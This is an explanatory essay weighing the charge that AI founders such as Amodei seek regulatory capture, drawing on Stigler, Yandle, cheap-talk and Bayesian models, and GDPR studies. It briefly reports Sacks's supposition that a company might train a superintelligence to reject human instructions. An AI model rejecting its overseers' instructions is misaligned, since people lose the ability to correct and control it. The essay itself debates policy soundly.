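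The two sides argued about regulation more generally in August 2026. Amodei said that equating regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world", because many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Both things happen, and we can't tell from either observation which kind of rule a particular AI bill contains.

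Erick Erickson's September column in Townhall is more useful because it points to specific terms. It contrasts audits, which have a fixed cost, with liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Amodei's September essay asked for auditing and, according to the column, did not mention product liability. Erickson adds that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that this looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion isn't independent evidence, but the point about liability is fair.

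Amodei addressed this claim on November 30. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would apply the law only to frontier companies. A founder who wanted to avoid lawsuits and hinder small firms would be unlikely to ask for this. Amodei's public position on state law also seems to have hardened. In October 2025 he still stressed that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, although he had opposed that year's attempt at a moratorium on them.

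Sacks was unmoved and wrote, according to Freedom Bunker, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" If Anthropic's lobbyists have asked for something milder than what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for in his essays, that would be good evidence for the market-closure version of the claim, and better evidence than anything in the essays.

The charge is most plausible for open-weight models. Townhall puts the best of them about four months behind the best closed models and argues that the gap will close unless the federal government preserves it. In an op-ed, Wilcox (2026) makes a similar complaint and also cites Anthropic's long campaign for limits on chip exports to China. Such limits could hold back Chinese competitors, but someone who feared an authoritarian government with powerful AI would also propose them, so Anthropic's support for them does not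 help distinguish a commercial motive from genuine concern.

The severity of the rules that companies will accept is better evidence of their motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that regulation would be harder on start-ups than on the big laboratories, but also notes that the people with "the most to lose from an AI slowdown" are lobbying hardest for it. If profit is their motive, they must expect rules that won't slow them much, and we should expect them to resist any rule that would.

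### Danger as advertising

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says Anthropic already has a marketing department and that it "is called 'existential risk.'" On this view, a maker who calls an unreleased model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and buyers and investors cannot easily judge the model for themselves. Critics often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because of possible misuse, but released in full later that year. In the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, manton (2026) notes that some of the people who worried about GPT-2 now run Anthropic, and that the model seems "quaint, not dangerous" today. A false alarm in 2019 is a reason to ask for better evidence now, but it does not show that anyone raised the alarm to sell something.

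Warnings should also do less to sell products that customers can try. A software company that uses Claude every day can judge from experience whether Claude writes good code. The claim that warnings help sales is therefore more plausible when they are aimed at investors or concern models that nobody outside the developer has used.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina raised a different possible mechanism when he asked Raw Story, "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?" A bank that fears attacks by AI agents may well buy AI to defend itself, perhaps from the company that warned it. But the threat can still be real, just as burglaries are real even though burglar-alarm makers profit from them. Budd wanted the companies to focus their engineering on safety.

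In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes part of the claim that warnings are a sales tactic. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls the whole process a "Race to the Top". A reputation for safety therefore helps Anthropic compete for staff and, at times, for business. But in his account this advantage comes from the company's practices, and a frightening forecast might not produce it.

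Warnings may also cost the company money. Gavin Baker's complaint about the backlash against data centers is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are good advertising, though both could be true if Anthropic gained while its industry lost. The Commerce Department based its June order against two Anthropic models on what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings prompted the order, but when a company describes its models as dangerous, officials may believe it and restrict them.

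Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation distrust the founders, so this distrust doesn't settle whether to regulate. Sacks distrusts Amodei and wants less regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing a share sale when he called for a slowdown. But Karpf wants more regulation. He thinks that leaving the companies unregulated is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and concludes that they should not be allowed to police themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

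### Distraction from present harms

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, gave this complaint a name in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". He used "criti-hype" to mean criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as frightening instead of wonderful. For example, a critic who says that an advertising algorithm controls people's minds repeats the seller's claim that the algorithm works. Vinsel wrote before ChatGPT existed and was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but the term has since become a common way to dismiss founders' warnings.

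The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender applied a similar argument to AI in a 2023 essay for *Scientific American* and in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They point to wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography, and argue that talk of human extinction makes the technology look more impressive and draws attention away from its victims. They want governments to regulate these existing harms, so they disagree with Sacks about policy at least as much as with Amodei.

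A company could gain from such a distraction. Wilcox mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books. If legislators spend their hearings on superintelligence, they have less time for copyright. But the argument also holds only if attention is scarce enough for one worry to push out another, and there is little sign of that in Congress so far. Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm, but no bill on catastrophic risk. It might still have done more about present harms if nobody had talked about extinction.

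The line between present and future harm has also become less clear. The July attack on Hugging Face had a real victim, and Amodei treats it as a small version of what he fears, so a legislator who studied it would be attending to both kinds of harm.

### Whether a believer would stop

On October 5, before Anthropic's share offering, Moreno wrote to Amodei that he could not understand how the company could ask Americans for their savings "while warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction", according to *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026). He also wrote that Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion. Sacks had made a similar point to CBS in September, saying that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity"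 and that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or step aside, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

The argument holds only if the danger would be smaller if the believer stopped. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25 percent if Anthropic keeps building and 30 percent if it leaves the field to less careful companies. A founder who believed both figures should continue, and he would be sincere in telling the public about the 25 percent. If his leaving would lower the chance to 20 percent, he should leave. The charge of insincerity therefore depends on how the two risks compare, which outsiders cannot observe and Amodei can only estimate.

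Amodei's estimate is convenient for him, which is a good reason to doubt it. He also admits, against his own estimate, that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company that isn't leading still has some pull. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and wants stricter rules than Amodei does, concludes that Anthropic could have its good influence from second place.

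Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is the right kind of answer to Sacks because it includes a condition for stopping. But the promise is difficult to test, because Amodei does not say in his essay what evidence would meet that condition, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time.

Moreno's point about the shares seems weaker. If Amodei believes his product could be catastrophic, telling investors is honest, and the law requires companies to disclose material risks anyway. It would have been worse to sell shares to the public while giving the warning only in private. Moreno also accuses him of causing panic, but even a sincere warning can do that.

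### "Go ahead"

The companies' main reply to the charge of insincerity is that one firm cannot slow down alone, because it would lose its place and somebody else would build the dangerous model. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

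In a made-up example, two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1. Racing while the other slows is worth 4, and slowing alone is worth 0. If the other laboratory slows, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, racing yields 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. An enforceable rule requiring both to slow down would make them better off, so a sincere founder could ask for one without slowing down first.

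Sacks attacked this reply in his post of September 13, which Townhall (2026) reproduces. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman. In his view, their two companies have a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and capability, and had themselves claimed their lead was widening. If nobody else is close, the two could slow the frontier by each deciding to slow down. He also thinks slowing is good business, because customers punish unpredictable models and slowing lowers the risk of lawsuits. He is in effect saying that the payoffs in the example are wrong. If slowing alone and racing alone were each worth 2, a laboratory would do better by slowing, whatever its rival did, and nobody would need a rule.

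So the disagreement is partly about how much a company loses by slowing down alone, and how quickly others could catch up. Amodei says American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That estimate helps his case, but recent events give it some support. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest, from November 18, leads an index of coding agents. The ranking is Google's own claim and covers only coding agents, but it suggests that a long pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would leave Google in front.

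A short pause is possible, but it sacrifices part of a company's lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of it. Anthropic has now accepted such a delay, moving the start of training for its next model from November to at least January. Sacks was right that the leaders had room to slow down a little without anyone's permission. Altman largely agreed, writing on the same day that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model for about two weeks.

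Sacks's position on antitrust is harder to follow. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption "so you can form a cartel". In the same post, he told them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Competition law may forbid such an agreement between rivals. Perhaps he meant that each company should decide separately, but then they could not rely on each other to hold back.

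The legal worry is older than the September essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Lawfare suggests the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say they will weigh the effects of good-faith safety research instead of treating cooperation as illegal in itself. Such guidance need not allow companies to agree on prices or anything else that hurts customers. A company that asked for much more would give Sacks better grounds for his suspicion.

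He also proposed a test. If the companies slowed down, they would "buy goodwill for the next conversation", and if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". As a test of sincerity, it could only count against the companies, because the post had already explained a slowdown as good business. Anthropic then delayed its training run and asked Congress for a binding law. Sacks answered that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

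One better reason for caution about the delay is that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, as saying of Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global brake, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down". The delay is some evidence against him, since it has a cost. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept to it, or extended it, after a rival's models overtook its own.

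The four versions of the charge call for different records:

| Version | What it predicts | Records that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Market closure | Founders support rules with high fixed costs for small rivals, and resist liability and severe duties on themselves. Their lobbyists ask for milder rules than their essays do. | Bill texts, company comments on drafts, lobbying and campaign filings, market shares after earlier regulation |
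| Sales | Orders or valuations rise after a warning, and rise more for the company that gave it than for its rivals. | Revenue and market prices around the dates of warnings, sales of security products, experiments with buyers and investors |
| Distraction | People who hear more about catastrophe care less about present harms, and legislators pass fewer laws against them. | Survey experiments, counts of news coverage, legislative records |
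| Insincerity | Founders dismiss the danger in private, and drop precautions when these become expensive. | Internal messages released in lawsuits, testimony from former staff, share-offering documents, the fate of voluntary delays once a rival moves ahead |

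## Economic theory of who gains from rules and whom to believe

The charge that AI founders want regulation for their own benefit rests on economic work from the 1970s and 1980s that explains when a firm can gain from a rule it must also obey. A separate body of theory deals with how far to believe someone who gains from being believed.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation by giving political parties votes and money, and that the rules then mainly benefit the industry. He rejected the idea that governments regulate mainly to protect the public, but he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*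 that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

Stigler asked why an industry would seek rules when it could ask for cash. His example was the quota system that limited American oil imports. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But a cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It will also try to hold back substitutes for its product and promote complements, as butter producers would like less margarine and more bread. For a company that sells access to a closed AI model, open-weight models are substitutes. A proposal that burdens open-weight models most therefore deserves closer scrutiny than one that burdens all developers equally.

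Stigler tested whether regulations follow economic interests by looking at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He explained separately that a small group can win such favours because they cost each voter so little that few find it worthwhile to learn about them. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing earlier, but called the results "not robust". A ProMarket commentary published fifty years after the article says that Stigler "overclaims", and his evidence is indeed much too thin to show what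 regulation does "as a rule".

In the truck example, the railroads probably gained where the limits were tight, and the truckers had to comply. A rule can therefore serve private interests without serving the firms it regulates. This also complicates the usual charge against AI companies, because critics must show that the company asking for an AI law gains from it, not just that somebody does.

Stigler's work on small firms is relevant to Amodei's defence that his proposals spare them. In 1959, the government gave the smallest refineries oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest 3.8 percent. Stigler considered this typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. He would therefore expect an exemption for start-ups even in a law that large companies had shaped. The exemption would still protect start-ups, but it is little evidence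 of who wrote the rest of the law.

Later economists have qualified the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of Sam Peltzman, who accepts much of Stigler's argument but adds that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which a large company can afford far more easily than a small one. On this view, evidence that incumbents gained from a rule does not show whether the public gained too.

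Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), reached a similar position from experience. He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this as an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, an idea Marc Andreessen later applied to AI, though Yandle's version concerns laws that close bars and liquor stores only on Sundays.

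Bootleggers gain from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because it closes their legal competitors while they keep selling. They would have no reason to support the ban if the police enforced it equally against them. This suggests checking whether a proposed AI duty would bind the company that asks for it. A licence that Anthropic already held and a newcomer could not get would benefit Anthropic as the Sunday ban benefits bootleggers, but a limit on training the most capable models would restrict Anthropic first. Yandle's theory does not imply that alcohol is harmless or that the Baptists are insincere.

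Yandle thought regulators also had their own interests. They prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, though a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at lower cost. A threshold based on the number of computing operations appeals to officials for the same reasons. So a cautious regulator may write a clumsy AI rule without any company pushing for it.

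*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports a different worry from the one David Sacks expresses. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, and the experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss at all, as a way companies exert that influence. Interviews record what experts believe and cannot show how often companies succeed. But the worry is consistent with Stigler's theory, since an industry strong enough to obtain a helpful rule can also block a burdensome one.

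### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Yandle explain why a firm might want a rule that keeps others out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) show when a firm profits from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. They were writing about antitrust law and considered many tactics, including boycotts and exclusive contracts, but they noted that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it. Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals survive.

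Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The small firms cut their output and the market price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, it gains when the price rises by more than its own average cost. With *m* for its market share, *d* for the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent, and *s* for the percentage by which the fringe's supply grows, the price rise is

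the rise in the fringe's marginal cost × *s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *d*].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, *s* is 2 and *d* is 1. The fraction is then 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that costs the fringe $10 a unit raises the price by $4.44, so if the dominant firm's own cost rises by $2, it gains $2.44 a unit. If customers are much readier to leave, so that *d* is 5, the price rises by only $1.38 and the dominant firm loses $0.62 a unit. Whether an AI company would gain therefore depends partly on how easily its customers could do without AI or buy it from somewhere the rule does not reach, such as China.

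An audit fits this model badly, because its cost barely depends on how much a company sells. Take an invented audit that costs $10 million a year for each of three firms, first without an exemption and then with one for firms whose revenue is below $500 million:

| Yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue, no exemption | Audit as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
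| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |

Without the exemption, the audit would probably put the smallest firm out of business. The exemption saves that firm but shifts the heaviest burden to the firm just above the threshold. That firm pays no more than before, but its payment is a share of revenue about 67 times as large as the biggest firm's, while slightly smaller competitors pay nothing. If all these firms keep 10 percent of revenue as profit, the $600 million firm earns $60 million and has $50 million left after the audit, about the same as a firm just under the threshold with nearly $500 million in revenue. A company approaching the threshold would therefore have to grow by about a fifth to avoid being worse off after crossing it. The FRONTIER Act's several tiers would spread this effect over more than one threshold without removing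 it.

Exemptions therefore address the complaint about garage start-ups but not the one about middle-sized challengers. A dominant company would most want to hold back the middle-sized firms, since a firm with $20 million in revenue does not threaten it yet.

A rule that burdens rivals doesn't necessarily benefit the leading firm, which has to pay for audits too. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit from raising fixed costs even when its own rise by as much as its rivals' or more, because the exit of one competitor can greatly increase the remaining firms' profits. In many standard models of markets with few firms, profit per firm rises at an increasing rate as the number of firms falls, because the remaining firms divide the profits among fewer and compete less fiercely.

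An invented market can illustrate one of those models. Before fixed costs, each firm would earn $576 million a year if there were four firms, $900 million if there were three, and $1.6 billion if there were two. Each firm's fixed costs are $600 million a year, so a fourth firm stays out and each of the three makes $300 million. A rule then raises each firm's fixed costs to $900 million. Three firms can no longer make a profit, and one leaves. The other two make $700 million each, more than twice what they made before, although the rule costs each of them $300 million a year.

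If the rule costs only $10 million, all three firms stay and each makes $290 million, $10 million less than before. For a pure fixed cost to help an incumbent, it must be large enough to push a rival out or keep one from entering. Frontier developers already spend billions of dollars on training, so the price of an audit alone seems unlikely to decide whether a company stays in the business, but a nine-month wait for one of a few qualified assessors might. The leader must also be sure that another firm will be the one to leave. When the firms are identical, the model has more than one possible outcome, so Hviid and Olczak need the further argument that rivals would read a firm's decision to raise costs as a sign that it means to stay.

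These models show that capture through safety rules is possible and when it is profitable. They contain no estimate of what an AI audit costs, how close any challenger is to giving up, or how readily customers would switch. Changing the assumption about any of these can turn the incumbent's predicted gain into a loss.

### How much an interested warning is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly leave the speaker worse off, but such a statement can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer who must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job if she were able, and miserable in the demanding one if she were less able, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability,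 because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

Most real cases fall between these two. In the classic paper on them, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey information, but only in coarse categories, and that the listener does better as their interests get closer.

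Suppose, for example, that the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A founder knows the true value and wants the public to act as though it were 0.1 higher, and the public knows about this bias. A precise report from him would be uninformative, because he would inflate it, the public would discount it, and he would inflate it further. But he can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The public responds to "below" as if the danger were 0.15 and to "above" as if it were 0.65, the middle of each range. If the true value is 0.2, he wants the public to believe 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, he truthfully says "below". If his bias were 0.25 or more, no dividing point would keep him truthful, and his statements would be uninformative.

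Amodei and the public share an interest in surviving, but their interests differ over Anthropic's revenue. If something like this model applies to him, his estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster is better read as "fairly high" than as a precise figure. However, the model assumes that the audience knows the direction and size of his bias, and his critics and defenders disagree about both.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can quantify how a motive affects a warning's credibility. Suppose that before hearing any warning you think there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. How much a warning should change that estimate depends on how likely the person would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The figures in this table are invented.

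| Person who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Your probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Loses by warning | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Always warns | 1 | 1 | 20% |

If 20 of 100 such dangers are real, the person in the first row, who gains by warning, warns about 18 of them (0.9 × 20) and about 56 of the 80 others (0.7 × 80). Of these 74 warnings, 18 are justified, or 24 percent. Somebody without a stake gives the same 18 justified warnings but only 8 false ones, so 69 percent are justified. Somebody who loses by warning misses more of the real dangers but raises so few false alarms that 12 of 16 warnings, or 75 percent, are justified.

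A strong motive thus removes nearly all the value of the testimony. In the extreme case, where the founder would warn whatever the facts, his warning should leave your estimate of the danger at 20 percent, where it started. His motive is a reason to disregard the warning, but it isn't evidence against the danger. Someone who concludes that the danger is a hoax because Anthropic stands to profit has moved from 20 percent to zero without justification.

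A warning could lower the probability of danger only if the founder were more likely to give it when the danger was absent than when it was present. That is conceivable, because a company that knew of a real defect might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits and talk about an imaginary one to draw attention away. But a critic who believes this needs evidence about what the company hides, not just evidence that it profits from what it says.

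The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose a company that would have to pay for audits denies the danger with probability 0.9 if the danger is not real and 0.7 if it is. Its denial lowers your estimate of the probability that the danger is real only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

When people with a stake in the matter agree, as Altman, Hassabis and Musk did with Amodei's September essay, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the first row's probabilities applied to all four men and each had judged independently, their warnings together would raise a 20 percent probability to about 41 percent. If they share a motive or were mostly following one another, the result should be closer to 24 percent, the same as for a single warning.

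Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for an AI founder, and the dispute about credibility is in effect about the third column. Amodei's warnings are almost worthless as evidence if the figure there is 0.7, but strong evidence if it is 0.1. One could estimate the figure from a long record of warnings that later proved right or wrong, but no such record exists yet for catastrophic risk, and a case like GPT-2 is a single observation.

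### Surprising advice and costly acts

A biased adviser can be worth listening to because of the bias. When he recommends the opposite of what his leanings would suggest, he gives a politician a warning that a neutral adviser could not. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) takes this point from Randall Calvert's 1985 model of how a rational politician uses imperfect advice.

Suppose a trade group opposes 95 percent of bad rules and 60 percent of good ones. If a rule initially seems as likely to be good as bad, the group's opposition lowers the chance that it is good from 50 to about 39 percent, while its support raises the chance to 89 percent. Support from a neutral expert who is right three times out of four would raise it only to 75 percent. So if the trade group CCIA backed a demanding federal audit, that would be much stronger evidence for the audit than its usual objections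 are against it. Sacks's remark that a company might train a superintelligence to reject human instructions also carries extra weight, because it goes against his case that the fears are overblown.

People disagree about which statement would be surprising coming from a founder. If you assume that companies want to sell AI, a founder who calls it dangerous is speaking against his interest and belongs in the third row of the table. If you assume that he wants a law that hurts competitors, he belongs in the first. The row also determines how much silence lowers the probability of danger. It falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent when the person with no stake says nothing, but only to about 10 percent when the person who loses by warning says nothing, because he would often have kept quiet anyway.

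Actions can help a listener decide whom to believe when words don't. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) reviews the theory of costly signals, which began with Michael Spence's account of education. In Spence's model, an able worker gets a degree to show her ability, and the employer believes the signal because a less able worker would find the same degree harder to get. A signal must be harder for a pretender to send than for an honest person. If every type of person sends the same signal, the listener learns nothing from it, however expensive it is.

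Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model costs money whether or not Amodei believes his own warnings. If he does believe them, he also gets a little more safety, which he values, so the sacrifice is smaller for him than for someone who only pretends to believe them. The delay is therefore evidence that he is sincere, but only weak evidence while it is short, since a pretender might well give up six weeks for good publicity.

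Support for liability is harder to interpret. A manufacturer who offers a warranty shows that he expects few failures, because a maker of bad goods would pay out more often. Similarly, a founder who accepts full liability shows some confidence that his product is safe. His support is good evidence against the charge that he wants protection from lawsuits, but poor evidence that he believes in the catastrophe he describes, because a founder who privately thought the danger was small would expect liability to cost him less.

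A listener can also try to replace testimony with facts that anyone can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Audits and mandatory incident reports would move some of the founders' claims from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure. Opponents who distrust Amodei and Altman therefore have a reason to want those particular rules, unless they think the auditors would be no more trustworthy than the companies.

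### Attacks on the person

Philosophers have studied the same problem in their work on ad hominem arguments, which attack the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. Douglas Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), separated two varieties that many textbooks put under one heading. In the circumstantial variety, the critic points to a conflict between a speaker's words and actions, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that the parent has no right to warn against cigarettes. In the bias variety, the critic says that the speaker has something to gain.

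Senator Bernie Moreno's question, how Anthropic can sell shares in a product that it says might kill people, is a circumstantial ad hominem. The charge that Anthropic wants regulatory capture is a bias ad hominem. Walton did not treat either type as always fallacious. Both can be fair reasons to ask a speaker for better evidence, and the bias charge is fair exactly to the extent that we were relying on the speaker's word. They become fallacies when the critic treats them as a refutation. For example, a parent who smokes but tells a child not to may be a hypocrite, but cigarettes still cause cancer, and the child could learn that from a doctor.

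Walton also discussed a more aggressive form, poisoning the well, in which the critic describes the speaker as so biased that nothing he could say or do would count in his favour. Sacks came close to this with his test of the companies' sincerity, which could only count against them. His test puts the founders in the last row of the table, where a warning has no value. If they belong there, their statements give him no evidence for or against the danger, and he has to look at the models and the incidents instead.

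## Studies of what regulation costs and whom it favours

The claim that regulation hurts start-ups is better supported than most claims in the dispute over AI, but the best evidence comes from laws about other things. Much of it concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and enforced from May 25, 2018. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground, often consent, for using people's personal data, and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. Because enforcement began on a known date, researchers could compare what companies did before and after, and sometimes compare Europe with places the law affected less.

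### Europe's privacy law

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared how the number of venture capital deals changed in the EU and in the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement began, monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fall was 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 percent for those that depended more on data.

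The study covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was largest in the first six months. Its method can also exaggerate the loss if investors moved their money from Europe to the United States. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals and 10 move from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but now has 18 percent fewer than the United States (90 against 110). But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such moves probably don't explain the whole fall.

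A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that foreign investors accounted for much of the retreat. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), a summary of their analysis of 97,717 deals, reports that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, while deals by EU investors showed no statistically significant fall. The Americans partly returned over time, and more of them joined European partners who knew the local rules. A revised version of the study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), stresses that European ventures lost funding as well as lead investors, who evaluate a company and organise its financing.

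If the GDPR deterred American investors because the law was unfamiliar, a federal AI law should deter them less from investing in American companies. The same reasoning partly supports the trade group CCIA's case for one national rule, since an investor can learn one law more easily than fifty state laws.

The most dramatic results concern phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number on offer fell by almost a third within a year, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The researchers often discovered new apps months after launch, which would have made recent launches look rarer than they were, so they compared each quarter's new apps at the same age. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000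 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps beyond what they paid. That figure leaves out privacy benefits that users don't notice.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google itself had removed many of these apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet a newer technical standard, then removed old apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018.

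This objection badly weakens the finding about apps that left the store. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google does not control. However, the fall began before May 2018. The researchers say developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible, but the law applied to any developer with European users, so the study has no unaffected developers to compare them with.

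The researchers' survey of 650 German developers gives smaller but more direct figures. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey covered only developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the effect.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, come closer to testing whether a rule favours large firms. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because of Google and Facebook. The increase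 did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests the sites themselves preferred the big suppliers.

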